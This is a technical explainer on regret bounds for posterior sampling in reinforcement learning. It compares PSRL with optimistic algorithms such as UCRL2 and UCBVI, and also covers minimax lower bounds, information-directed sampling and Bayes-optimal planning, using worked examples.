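An optimistic algorithm uses its confidence widths to compute its policy. Jaksch and colleagues find UCRL2's policy with a modified Bellman recursion. For each transition row with confidence width d, the recursion moves probability d/2 from the next states with the lowest values to the one with the highest value.

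Take the row from the earlier example, where five transitions gave frequencies of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and the three states are worth 1, 2 and 10. The expected next value under these frequencies is 1.2. With a width of 0.4, UCRL2 would move probability 0.2 from state 1 to state 3, which changes the row to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and raises the expected value to 3.0. But the width in the algorithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{n}},$$

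where t is the current step. After five visits it is larger than 2, the greatest possible distance between two rows. UCRL2 therefore plans as if the action always led to state 3, with an expected value of 10. With two actions and δ = 0.05, it takes more than 3,000 visits to bring the width down to 0.4. PSRL, by contrast, gives state 3 a probability above 0.2 in only about 7% of its draws after the same five transitions.

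The constant 14 in this formula comes from the proof. If a tighter inequality allowed 7 instead, UCRL2 would explore less and probably collect more reward. The proof for PSRL uses confidence sets of the same kind, but the agent never computes them, so a tighter inequality would improve the bound without changing the agent's actions.

The difference also affects computation. Russo and Van Roy consider a linear reward with unknown coefficients, where the available actions are the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Finding the best action for a sampled set of coefficients is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. Maximizing the usual upper confidence bound over the same actions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. An optimistic agent then has to use a simpler, larger confidence set, which makes it explore more than necessary.

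Posterior sampling needs a full probability model of the environment and a way to sample from its posterior. Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that choosing a suitable prior can be difficult for complicated classes of functions. They add that an upper confidence bound may be the better choice when a simple and efficient one is available.

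## How close does posterior sampling come to the lowest possible regret?

With T = KH, the 2013 bound for PSRL, HS√(AT), becomes S√(AH³K). To judge this bound, we need a lower bound, an amount of regret that every algorithm incurs in at least one MDP of the same size. The minimax rate is the slowest growth in regret that an algorithm can guarantee over the whole class of MDPs.

### Regret that no algorithm can avoid

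*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proved lower bounds with a family of MDPs that behave like one very large bandit. Each can be pictured as a journey in which a traveller may first wait at the start for up to a third of the episode. She then follows branching roads, with no randomness, to one of several last junctions and picks a final road. That road leads to a good town with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a bad one. The only reward is 1 for each step she spends in the good town during the last part of the episode, so waiting doesn't reduce her total reward. One combination of waiting time, junction and final road raises the probability of reaching the good town to 1/2 + ε, but she doesn't know which.

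With 9 states, 5 actions and 21 steps, there are 7 waiting times, 5 last junctions and 5 final roads, which make 175 combinations. The good town gives reward for 12 steps. If ε is 0.1, the learner needs roughly 100 episodes per combination to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, so checking every combination takes about 17,500 episodes. Each episode with a wrong combination lowers the expected reward by 1.2.

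In general there are about HSA combinations, and each needs about 1/ε² trips. If ε is about √(HSA/K), K episodes are too few to find the right one. The traveller then loses about Hε in most episodes, which adds up to K × H × √(HSA/K) = √(SAH³K). By the exact theorem, any algorithm's regret in the hardest of these MDPs is at least √(SAH³K)/118 once K is at least HSA.

The waiting time matters only because the probabilities may differ from step to step, which makes the MDP time-inhomogeneous. In a time-homogeneous MDP, the probabilities are the same at every step, so only about SA combinations remain and the lower bound becomes √(SAH²K).

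Both bounds also apply to Bayesian regret. The proof averages the regret over all combinations, which is equivalent to giving the traveller a uniform prior over them. Even the Bayes-optimal policy has regret of order √(SAH³K) under that prior. Regret can be far lower under an easier prior.

The 2013 bound for PSRL exceeds the time-homogeneous lower bound by a factor of √(SH), which is about 14 with 10 states and 20 steps per episode. In 2017 it wasn't clear how much of this gap an algorithm could close. An earlier argument suggested that the lower bound was √(SAH³K), but Osband and Van Roy pointed out that the proof was wrong.

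### One value function or all of them

The factor of √S comes from bounding the one-step error for every value function at once. Goo and Hong calculate the effect for a row of the transition matrix that leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, with 10,000 observed transitions and values between 0 and 20. If the value function is fixed in advance, the expected next value estimated from the observed frequencies is off by at most 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.79 for the worst value function chosen after seeing the data. The ratio between the two errors grows as √S.

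Osband and Van Roy describe the same loss geometrically. An optimistic algorithm that sets a separate interval for each state allows every combination of values inside a box. The plausible combinations form an ellipse, because the estimates are unlikely to all be too low at once. The optimistic agent ends up at a corner of the box, which is about √S times too far out. In the earlier example with 100 towns, this is why the optimistic estimate was off by 0.2 instead of 0.02.

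Removing the factor for PSRL required showing that p·V, the expected next value under a sampled row p, is no more spread out than a normal variable whose variance does not depend on S. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning*, proved this for a fixed value function V with values between 0 and 1. If the Dirichlet parameters sum to C, with C at least 2, then a normal variable with the same mean as p·V and variance 1/C has the same distribution as p·V plus noise whose mean is zero given p·V. Tail bounds for the normal variable that rely on averages of convex functions, such as exponentials, therefore also hold for p·V.

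The proof compares the Dirichlet row with the normal variable through an intermediate row that has only two outcomes. This row replaces each next state with a random choice between the best and worst states, keeping the average value the same. For the row with parameters (13/3, 4/3, 1/3) and values 1, 2 and 10, the middle state's parameter of 4/3 splits into 0.15 for the best state and 1.19 for the worst. The mean stays at 1.72, and the standard deviation rises from 0.77 to 0.92. The matching normal variable has a standard deviation of 9/√6 = 3.67, where 9 is the range of the values. Showing that a beta variable is less spread out than this normal one takes several pages of calculus, and Osband and Van Roy regret not finding a more elegant argument.

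The normal variable is much wider than necessary in this example, but its width does not increase with the number of states. Adding up the errors over all visits gives a Bayesian regret of at most 10H√(SAT log(4SAT)), which is √(SAH³K) if we ignore the constant and the logarithm.

The theorem assumes independent Dirichlet rows. The proof must also account for a value function that is not fixed, because the agent computes it from the same sampled MDP as the row. If the rules may differ from step to step and the rows are independent, this causes no difficulty, since the values at step h + 1 depend only on rows for later steps. In a time-homogeneous MDP, the case Osband and Van Roy treat, the same row also affects later values. They argue that the error is still no more optimistic than with the most favourable fixed value function. With two states this is easy to check, because the error is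 at most H times the error in one probability. With more states they need an induction over the entries of the row.

### Variances that cannot all be large

The remaining factor of √H comes from treating each step as if its next value could vary over the full range from 0 to H. Suppose H is 20. The variance of a number between 0 and 20 is at most 100, so the bound allows a total variance of 2,000 over the 20 steps. But the total reward of an episode also lies between 0 and 20, so its variance is at most 100. For a fixed policy with known rewards, the variances of the next values add up, on average, to the variance of the total reward, so they average at most 5 per step. They can't be large at every step because an agent that loses most of its future reward in one bad transition has little left to lose in the next.

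Osband and Van Roy expected this effect to remove the √H and conjectured that PSRL's Bayesian regret is of order √(SAH²K) in time-homogeneous MDPs with independent Dirichlet rows. This rate would explain the N³ growth in their chain experiments, because the average regret per episode would fall to 0.1 after about 100 × SAH² episodes, which grows as N³ when S and H both equal N.

### Can an optimistic algorithm do as well?

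Osband and Van Roy also argued that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would probably take too much computation to run. It would have to optimise over the ellipse instead of the box, which is NP-hard in linear bandits. They left open whether it is also NP-hard in finite MDPs.

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017), presented at the same conference, introduced UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that takes about as much computation per episode as solving a known MDP. It avoids the problem by adding its bonuses during backward induction, where it caps values at H, instead of searching a set of MDPs. Each bonus only has to cover the error in the expected next-state value under the true optimal value function, which is unknown but fixed. This removes the √S factor. In the refined version, the bonus depends on the observed variance of the next-state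 values, and the limit on total variance removes the √H factor.

For large K, the refined version has regret of order √(SAH²K) with high probability in every MDP. From 2017, then, tractable optimism had a better proven rate than PSRL, and Osband and Van Roy's prediction was wrong for finite MDPs.

Their practical point is better supported. The simple version of UCBVI uses the bonus 7HL/√n, where L is a logarithm. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode, 100,000 total steps and a failure probability of 0.05, L is about 20, and the bonus stays above H until the agent has tried a state-action pair almost 20,000 times. Each pair gets only 2,000 visits on average, so the agent would treat nearly every action as equally good throughout the run. The constants in the refined version's theorem are larger still. In this example its bound exceeds HK, the largest possible regret over K episodes,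 until K reaches about 40 billion.

### Paying for information with regret

Another group of proofs avoids confidence sets and measures what the agent learns. Russo and Van Roy developed this approach for bandits. Goo and Hong describe how it applies to MDPs. Choose a learning target Z, such as the optimal policy, and let $I_k$ be the expected information about Z that episode k provides. The information ratio is the squared expected regret of an episode divided by $I_k$. If it never exceeds Γ, then

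$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\Gamma I_k}\le\sqrt{K\,\Gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}(Z)},$$

where Ent(Z) is the entropy of Z under the prior, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about it at the start. The last step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the agent cannot learn more about Z than it didn't know.

Let Z be whether the unknown road is better than the known one. Its entropy is 0.688 in natural logarithms. A trip on the unknown road lowers this by 0.130 on average, and posterior sampling takes that road with probability 0.45, so the first journey provides 0.058 units of information. The expected regret of that journey is 0.124, which gives a ratio of 0.26. If the ratio never rose above 0.26, the traveller's regret over 1,000 journeys would be at most √(1,000 × 0.26 × 0.688), or about 13.

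Hao and Lattimore used this approach in 2022 to claim a bound for PSRL. Their proof replaced the true MDP with a simpler surrogate to reduce the entropy of the target. In 2023 Moradipari and colleagues found and corrected an error in the construction of the surrogate. The bound they proved is of order λH√(SAK) plus a constant T₀, where λ is a "value diameter" that depends on the prior and is at most H + 1. When λ is below √H, the leading term is smaller than √(SAH³K), so a favourable prior can improve the bound. When λ is near its maximum, the leading term is larger than √(SAH³K) by a factor of about √H. The result requires independent steps, a posterior that converges to the true MDP, and a positive probability of visiting the relevant states. T₀ can be large for some priors.

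Goo and Hong give an example of why it is hard to extend this approach to all priors. An agent moves at random to one of A junctions, each with A roads, and only one road at each junction leads to a reward. Under one prior, the same unknown road number is right at every junction. This prior has low entropy, but each failed attempt rules out only one number, so the agent gives up a lot of reward for the information it gains. Under another prior, the right road at each junction is either the first or the second, independently of the other junctions. This prior has high entropy, but a single visit to a junction reveals the right road there.

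| Prior, with A = 100 | Largest information ratio | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same road number everywhere | 17.5 | 4.6 | 81 |
| First or second road, independently | 0.36 | 69.3 | 25 |
| Largest ratio with largest entropy | 17.5 | 69.3 | 1,213 |

Bounding the ratio and the entropy separately over all priors gives the values in the last row, which no single prior produces. The resulting regret bound is almost four times too large here, and the excess grows with A.

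### A proof for every prior

In September 2026 Goo and Hong proved that unmodified PSRL reaches the minimax rate in time-inhomogeneous MDPs. For every prior and every K,

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le C\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\ell}+C\,S^2AH^2\,\ell,$$

where C is a constant and ℓ is the product of two logarithms.

Their proof starts like the one from 2013 and reduces regret to one-step errors. The difficult part of such an error is $(P_k-P)\cdot V_k$, where P is the true row, $P_k$ the sampled row, and $V_k$ the optimal value function of the sampled MDP at the next step. Since $P_k$ and $V_k$ come from the same draw, and the prior may link them in any way, we cannot treat $V_k$ as fixed. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat P$ between the two rows. With V* for the true optimal value function,

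$$(P_k-P)\cdot V_k=\underbrace{(P_k-\hat P)\cdot V_k}_{\text{sampled row, sampled values}}+\underbrace{(\hat P-P)\cdot V^*}_{\text{true row, true values}}+\underbrace{(\hat P-P)\cdot(V_k-V^*)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Suppose the observed frequencies of moving to three next states are (0.8, 0.2, 0). The true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the states' true values are 1, 2 and 8. The sampled probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the sampled values are 1, 3 and 10. The error is the difference between the sampled and true probabilities, weighted by the sampled values, which is 0.9. It equals 1.8 − 0.7 − 0.2. The 1.8 is the sampled probabilities' deviation from the observed frequencies, weighted by the sampled values. The 0.7 is the true probabilities' deviation from the observed frequencies, weighted by the true values, and the 0.2 is that same deviation weighted by the sampled values minus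 the true values.

Each of the first two terms pairs a row with the value function of the same MDP. For any one MDP, that value function is a fixed list of numbers. If the MDP is the true one, each observed transition gives an independent draw from the list, and the average of n draws differs from its expected value by about the standard deviation divided by √n, with no factor of S. Goo and Hong include an MDP in their confidence set only if the observed averages of its own value function are about this close to the expected values computed from its rows. The true MDP is in the set with high probability. Because the set depends only on the history, the sampled MDP is in it with the same probability. The proof avoids the √S factor because it never needs a bound that holds for all MDPs at once.

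The mismatch term has no such pairing because $V_k-V^*$ depends on the data. Goo and Hong therefore use a bound that holds for every function, of order √(S × variance/n), where the variance is that of $V_k-V^*$ under the true row. This bound reintroduces a factor of √S, so they have to show that the variance becomes small.

### The variance of the difference

Goo and Hong bound all the variances with one inequality. Take any functions $v_1,\dots,v_{H+1}$ with values between −H and H, where the last is zero. Along the states that the agent visits in the true MDP,

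$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(v_{h+1})\le 2H\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big|v_h(s_h)-P\cdot v_{h+1}\big|.$$

To prove it, we write each variance as the average of the square minus the square of the average. We then pair the average square of $v_{h+1}$ at one step with the squared average at the next step, which leaves differences of the form $v_h^2-(P\cdot v_{h+1})^2$. Each is at most $2H(v_h-P\cdot v_{h+1})$.

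For v = V*, by the Bellman equation, the difference on the right equals the step's reward plus the agent's loss from not choosing the best action. Over an episode, the rewards add up to at most H and the losses add up to the regret Δ, so the total variance is at most 2H² + 2HΔ. A cruder bound would allow a variance of order H² at each of the H steps. The sampled value function has a similar bound, with one-step errors in place of Δ.

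For $v=V_k-V^*$, the rewards cancel except for the error in the sampled rewards. The total variance is therefore at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret, with no separate term of order H². It is small when both are small.

It remains to add everything up. The sum of 1/n over all visits is at most about SAH, apart from a logarithm, because there are SAH rows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first two terms contribute about √(SAH × H²K) = √(SAH³K). Let R be the total of the regret and the one-step errors. The mismatch contributes about √(S × SAH × HR). Without constants and logarithms, this gives

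$$R\le\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2+\sqrt{S^2AH^2\,R}.$$

The last square root is at most R/2 + S²AH²/2. Moving R/2 to the left-hand side and doubling both sides gives R ≤ 2√(SAH³K) + 3S²AH², so the mismatch adds only a term that doesn't grow with K. If Goo and Hong had bounded the variance of $V_k-V^*$ by the variances of $V_k$ and $V^*$ separately, a term of order H² would have remained in every episode, and the leading term would have kept the extra √S.

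### Does this settle the 2017 conjecture?

The conjecture concerns time-homogeneous MDPs, where the lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H. Goo and Hong treat them in an appendix. Since a row is now the same at every step, the agent can pool its observations from all steps, and there are SA rows to learn instead of SAH. The variance argument doesn't change. For every prior, the regret is then of order

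$$\sqrt{SAH^2K}+S^2AH+SAH^2,$$

without constants and logarithms. The leading term is the conjectured one, and the result doesn't need independent Dirichlet rows.

The new theorem still differs from the conjecture in two ways. First, the conjecture allows observed rewards with unbounded noise, as long as the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, while Goo and Hong assume that the observed rewards themselves lie between 0 and 1. Their proof can probably be extended easily to noisy rewards, because it uses observed rewards only to estimate their means, and similar bounds exist for noisy rewards. Second, the conjecture states that no algorithm can do better. This is true for the class of all priors, but the hard prior behind the lower bound has exactly one good combination, so its rows are strongly dependent. Osband and Van Roy listed as an open question whether independent Dirichlet priors can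 be as hard, and the new theorem does not address it.

### The bounds side by side

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) removed the last logarithms from the worst-case bound with a variant of UCBVI, the first algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to a constant for large K. The original UCBVI keeps the same logarithm in its bonus however often the agent has tried an action. In the new bonus, the logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate, so the value estimates are sometimes too low, and the proof has to bound the effect of these underestimates.

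The table omits constants and any logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates each bound for 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes, where the maximum possible regret is HK = 2 million.

| Result | Regret | Rules across steps | Assumptions | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL, Osband and colleagues (2013) | Bayesian | Same | Any prior, rewards in [0, 1] | S√(AH³K) | 632,000 |
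| PSRL, Osband and Van Roy | Bayesian | Same | Independent Dirichlet rows, mean rewards in [0, 1] | √(SAH³K) | 200,000 |
| PSRL, Moradipari and colleagues (2023) | Bayesian | May differ | Independent steps, convergent posterior, large K | λH√(SAK) + T₀ | 45,000λ + T₀ |
| PSRL, Goo and Hong | Bayesian | May differ | Any prior, rewards in [0, 1] | √(SAH³K) + S²AH² | 400,000 |
| PSRL, Goo and Hong | Bayesian | Same | Any prior, rewards in [0, 1] | √(SAH²K) + S²AH + SAH² | 75,000 |
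| UCBVI, Azar and colleagues | Worst-case | Same | Known rewards | √(SAH²K) + S²AH² + √(H³K) | 273,000 |
| UCBVI variant, Zamir and colleagues | Worst-case | May differ | Known rewards, large K | √(SAH³K) | 200,000 |
| Lower bound, Domingues and colleagues | Both | Same | | √(SAH²K) | 45,000 |
| Lower bound, Domingues and colleagues | Both | May differ | | √(SAH³K) | 200,000 |

These rates describe long runs. In the example, the leading term of Goo and Hong's time-inhomogeneous bound, √(SAH³K), falls below the trivial bound HK only after SAH = 1,000 episodes. The extra term, S²AH², falls below HK only after S²AH = 10,000 episodes, and below the leading term only after S³AH = 100,000. Including the logarithms raises these numbers a great deal. Even with the unspecified constants set to 1, the leading term then stays above HK for about 540,000 episodes. Goo and Hong acknowledge that their bound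 is not sharp for small K.

None of this slows PSRL down, but the UCBVI variant uses the constants from its proof to choose actions. In the example, its published bonus would stay above H until the agent had visited a row tens of millions of times. Zamir and colleagues say better constants are likely possible.

The theorems also don't quite cover the version of PSRL that Osband and Van Roy ran. As in the 2013 simulations, the reward prior was Gaussian, this time with mean 0 and variance 1 for each mean reward. About two thirds of the mean rewards drawn from this prior fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that all the theorems assume, so the expected total reward for an episode in a sampled MDP can be above H or below 0. The N³ growth measured on the chain is therefore evidence about PSRL with a prior that the bounds don't cover.

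## When does posterior sampling do worse than the Bayes-optimal policy?

The bounds in the last section describe how fast the regret of posterior sampling grows for the hardest prior, up to a constant factor. They don't imply that it is the best policy for a given prior and number of episodes. The gap between it and the Bayes-optimal policy can be anything from negligible to very large.

### The road over three journeys

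Suppose the traveller makes three journeys and redraws p before each one. We can find her expected total reward by working backwards, as for the Bayes-optimal policy, except that at each belief we average the values of the two roads instead of taking the higher one. The weights come from the probability that the drawn p is above 0.55.

| Journeys left | Belief | Chance of unknown road | Known road first | Unknown road first | Average |
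|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0.834 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.717 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.698 | 0.55 | 0.667 | 0.631 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.528 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.425 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.529 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.203 | 0.55 | 0.333 | 0.506 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 0.091 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.523 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.698 | 1.181 | 1.321 | 1.279 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 1.078 | 1.069 | 1.074 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.203 | 1.056 | 0.858 | 1.016 |
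| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 1.624 | 1.647 | 1.634 |

The entry 1.321, for example, is the value of taking the unknown road at belief (2, 1) with two journeys left. The first journey is worth 0.667. With probability 2/3 it leads to belief (3, 1), worth 0.717 under sampling, and otherwise to (2, 2), worth 0.529.

Posterior sampling therefore earns 1.634 over three journeys, compared with 1.725 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 1.650 for a traveller who acts on the posterior mean and never leaves the known road. With so few journeys, sampling does slightly worse than not learning.

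Posterior sampling falls 0.091 short of the Bayes-optimal policy because it explores too little at the start and too much at the end. On the first journey, when information is most useful, she takes the known road 55% of the time, which lowers her expected total by 0.037. On the last journey information is of no use, but she still sometimes takes whichever road looks worse, which loses another 0.033. The second journey accounts for the remaining 0.021.

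### Why the order changes over many journeys

A traveller who acts on the posterior mean loses 0.65125 − 0.55, or about 0.101, on every journey, because she never learns anything that could change her choice. Under posterior sampling the expected loss is 0.124 on the first journey, 0.105 on the second, 0.091 on the third and 0.079 on the fourth, and it keeps falling towards zero as she becomes more certain about p.

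Sampling already earns more than the posterior-mean policy over four journeys, 2.206 against 2.200. The posterior-mean policy loses about 101 over a thousand journeys, and its loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of journeys. The Bayes-optimal policy stays ahead of both, earning 2.342 over four journeys.

Posterior sampling needs more time to perform well when there are more actions to try. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms until his friends arrive. Suppose there are 1,000 arms with flat priors and he has time for 100 plays. Thompson sampling plays the arm with the highest of 1,000 draws, which is nearly always one he hasn't tried, so he uses about 19 plays out of 20 on new arms and wins only a little over 50 times. If he instead stays with each arm until it first fails, he wins more than 70 times. Russo and colleagues point to a variant,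 satisficing Thompson sampling, that explores less because it looks for an action that is close enough to optimal.

### An action that only gives information

Now suppose that 100 roads leave the fork and exactly one, equally likely to be any of them, leads to the good town. Another path leads to an office with a map. Going there earns no reward, but the map shows which road leads to the good town.

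Posterior sampling never visits the office, because the best policy in each of the 100 MDPs it might draw is to take the right road. The traveller instead tries the roads one at a time. The right road is equally likely to come anywhere in her order, so she makes (0 + 1 + … + 99)/100 = 49.5 failed trips on average, each with a loss of 1. A traveller who goes to the office first loses exactly 1. This is the Bayes-optimal plan if she has at least two journeys to make, but guessing a road is better if she has only one.

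Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use a version of this example in which the extra action gives a small reward whose size identifies the best action. They point out that algorithms based on upper confidence bounds fail in the same way, because an action known to be inferior never has the highest bound.

This is all consistent with the minimax theorem. With 101 actions and 10,000 rounds, √(AK) is about 1,000, so a regret of 49.5 is well within the bound. This prior is easy only for an agent that will give up reward for information.

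Russo and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived and offer others that are closer to practice. In one, a single feature out of d determines the reward, and an action can spread its weight over several features. If d is 128, Thompson sampling tests one feature at a time and loses 63.5 in reward on average. An agent that spreads its weight over half of the remaining candidates in each round finds the feature in seven rounds and loses about 6. This search doesn't lower the expected reward of the current round. In the first round, for example, a 1/2 chance of 1/64 is the same on average as a 1/128 chance of 1. In another example, a shop can show a customer of unknown type several products at once. Thompson sampling always shows products for a single type, because that would be best if the type were known, but a mixed selection finds the type several times faster.

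### Choosing by regret and information together

Russo and Van Roy's reply to these examples is information-directed sampling. The agent makes the information ratio as small as possible. If Δ(a) is the expected regret of action a and g(a) is the expected information gain about which action is optimal, it finds the probabilities π(a) that minimise

$$\frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g(a)},$$

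and draws its action from them.

In the map example, a trip to the office has a regret of 1 and an information gain of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so its ratio is 0.22. Trying one of the roads has a ratio of 17.5, the same as in the last section's example, where the same unknown road number was right at every junction. Going to the office with probability 1 therefore minimizes the ratio.

For the original fork, let q be the probability of taking the unknown road. The known road gives no information, so the ratio is

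$$\frac{\big(\Delta_{\text{known}}+q\,(\Delta_{\text{unknown}}-\Delta_{\text{known}})\big)^2}{q\,g_{\text{unknown}}}.$$

If the unknown road has the higher expected regret, this is smallest at q = Δ_known/(Δ_unknown − Δ_known), or at q = 1 if that fraction is above 1. On the first journey the fraction is 0.101/0.05, about 2, so the traveller is certain to take the unknown road. After one bad trip it is 0.030/0.217, so she tries the road again with probability 0.14. Over three journeys she earns 1.687 with this rule, about halfway between what she earns with posterior sampling and with the Bayes-optimal policy. But the rule ignores the time remaining. At belief (2, 2), for instance, she takes the unknown road even on the last journey.

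The random choice is necessary because, without the 0.14 chance of leaving the known road, the traveller would get stuck on it, as she does when she acts on the posterior mean.

Thompson sampling is one of the available ways to set the probabilities, so the new rule's information ratio is never larger than Thompson sampling's, and every regret bound derived by bounding that ratio also holds for the new rule. Russo and Van Roy also tested the rule on ordinary bandits, where Thompson sampling already does well. The table gives the average regret over 2,000 runs and the regret exceeded in the worst 5% of runs. For the last two problems, they used a simpler measure of information based on variances.

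| Problem | Information-directed, average | Thompson, average | Information-directed, worst 5% | Thompson, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, rewards 0 or 1 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| 10 arms, Gaussian rewards | 58.4 | 69.1 | 158.1 | 126.5 |
| 30 actions, linear rewards | 29.2 | 38.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

The average improves in every row, but with Gaussian rewards the bad runs are worse than those of Thompson sampling.

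The rule also takes more computation than Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomise over more than two actions, so it can check every pair. This takes time proportional to the square of the number of actions. With 10 arms, each decision took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.000025 for Thompson sampling. With 70 arms it took 0.19 seconds, while Thompson sampling was hardly slower. When no formula exists for the regret and the information gain, the agent has to estimate them from posterior samples. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) does this for problems in which each action is an intervention on a known network of causes, and its regret bound includes an additional term for the estimation error.

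### From bandits to whole policies

In an MDP, the choice is between policies, and there are far too many to check in pairs. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing the rule exactly might take time exponential in S and H. They replace the ratio with a sum and choose the policy with the highest value of

$$\text{expected reward of the episode}+\lambda\times\text{information gained in the episode},$$

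where the information is about the whole MDP and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. If the unknown rows for different steps are independent, the information adds up over the steps. Each step contributes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the unknown row and its posterior mean. The information therefore acts as a bonus on each state-action pair, and the agent can find the policy by backward induction.

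The unknown road's bonus is 0.193λ at belief (1, 1) and 0.110λ at (2, 2). With three journeys, the traveller follows the Bayes-optimal plan for any λ between 0.26 and 0.45. The right weight depends on the number of journeys, as it does for the count-based bonuses.

Hao and Lattimore prove a Bayesian regret bound of order √(S³A²H⁴K), ignoring logarithms, for both the ratio and the sum. This is S√(AH) times the lower bound for these MDPs, a factor of 100 with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. Posterior sampling therefore has a much sharper guarantee, even though the information-directed rule can do far better on particular problems. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that information-directed sampling often outperforms Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically, where seeking information is useful. Its agents minimise a ratio for the next action only, given their current situation.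 Hao and Lattimore point out that this saves a lot of computation in MDPs, but that nobody has proved a regret bound for it there.

Rewarding information about the whole MDP can also lead the agent to learn things it doesn't need. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that can show a customer any selection of its products. Showing all of them is always best, because the customer then picks her favourite. But an agent with a bonus for learning her full ranking will hide the favourite to find out what she would choose next. A bonus for information about the optimal action doesn't cause this, because the agent already knows that showing everything is optimal.

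### Full planning against sampling with a realistic prior

Small examples don't show how large the gap is in practice. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, Guez, Silver and Dayan examined the gap on a task with real data, using BAMCP, the tree search that approximates Bayes-optimal planning. An agent sees mushrooms one at a time from a set of 8,124, along with attributes such as colour and smell. It can skip each mushroom for a reward of 0 or eat it, which earns 5 if the mushroom is edible and loses 15 if it is poisonous. About 52% are edible, so eating mushrooms regardless of their attributes loses 4.6 per mushroom on average. Future rewards are discounted by γ = 0.97 per step.

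The prior assumes that mushrooms fall into an unknown number of groups, each with its own typical attributes, which is at best a rough description of real mushrooms. BAMCP still earned a positive return over 150 steps starting from no data. Thompson sampling with the same prior earned less. Its return improved a lot when the agent began with 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms, but stayed below BAMCP's. The version that keeps one draw for many steps, as PSRL does, did even worse because it reacted more slowly to new observations.

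One reason is that sampling takes an action with the probability that it is best, however large the possible loss. In this model, a draw from the posterior determines whether the mushroom in front of the agent is edible. If the agent thinks the chance is 52%, it eats the mushroom in 52% of draws, although eating is worthwhile on its own only above 75%. A simpler example in the same paper offers a choice between an action that either pays or costs money and one that pays nothing. If the first action is equally likely to pay 1 or cost 100, sampling takes it half the time and loses about 25 on average. Such losses are consistent with the regret bounds, which grow with the range of the rewards.

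The second experiment used artificial tasks drawn from the agent's own prior, so a wrong prior could not explain the results. Each task offered three untried arms, each with a reward of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, and the agent could always skip to the next task for zero reward. The average reward of an untried arm is −0.8, so an agent that acts on the posterior mean never tries one and earns zero. When there are few groups of tasks, trying arms is worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns in later tasks. When nearly every task belongs to a new group, it can't, and the best policy is to skip every task. BAMCP earned a positive return in the first case and close to zero in the second. Thompson sampling kept trying arms in both. In a task from a new group, it samples a positive reward for at least one of the three arms with probability 1 − (3/5)³, or 78%.

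The comparison with optimism is weaker because Guez, Silver and Dayan ran an optimistic algorithm on the mushroom task only with logistic regression, a simpler model that lacked the richer prior. They judged the algorithm too optimistic for discounted rewards, though they acknowledged that it does well over long runs on large data sets.

All these tests discount future reward, which favours an agent that does well early. Committing to one draw can also be inefficient in such problems. Suppose an agent starts one step from the left end of a very long corridor, with the reward equally likely to be at either end. The Bayes-optimal agent checks the near end first. PSRL heads for the far end half the time, so it collects half as much reward. Guez, Silver and Dayan stress that PSRL's guarantees concern a different objective, regret. They also expect planning to add little in some problems, such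 as bandits with γ close to 1, where many simple rules do well.

### Finding the best policy in the fewest episodes

So far we have counted every reward earned during learning. A researcher who can experiment in a simulator may care only about the final policy. Regret is then the wrong objective, because it penalises inferior actions even when they give the most information.

Suppose p is 0.45 and the traveller wants to know, with 95% confidence, which road is better. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) gives a lower bound which implies that she needs at least about 106 trips on the unknown road on average. Under posterior sampling, those trips become rare while she still needs more of them. After 50 such trips with typical results, she takes the unknown road on only about 8% of her journeys, and she learns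 nothing from the others.

Kone and Jamieson's algorithm, PIPS, still draws MDPs from the posterior, but uses them to find doubts about its current answer. In each episode it does the following:

1. Compute the best policy for the MDP estimated from the data so far.
2. Draw MDPs from a widened posterior until one appears in which that policy is not optimal. This one is the challenger.
3. Give each state-action pair a reward equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated MDP and the challenger there.
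4. Improve an exploration policy for these rewards by one step. With a small probability that shrinks over time, explore a randomly chosen pair instead.

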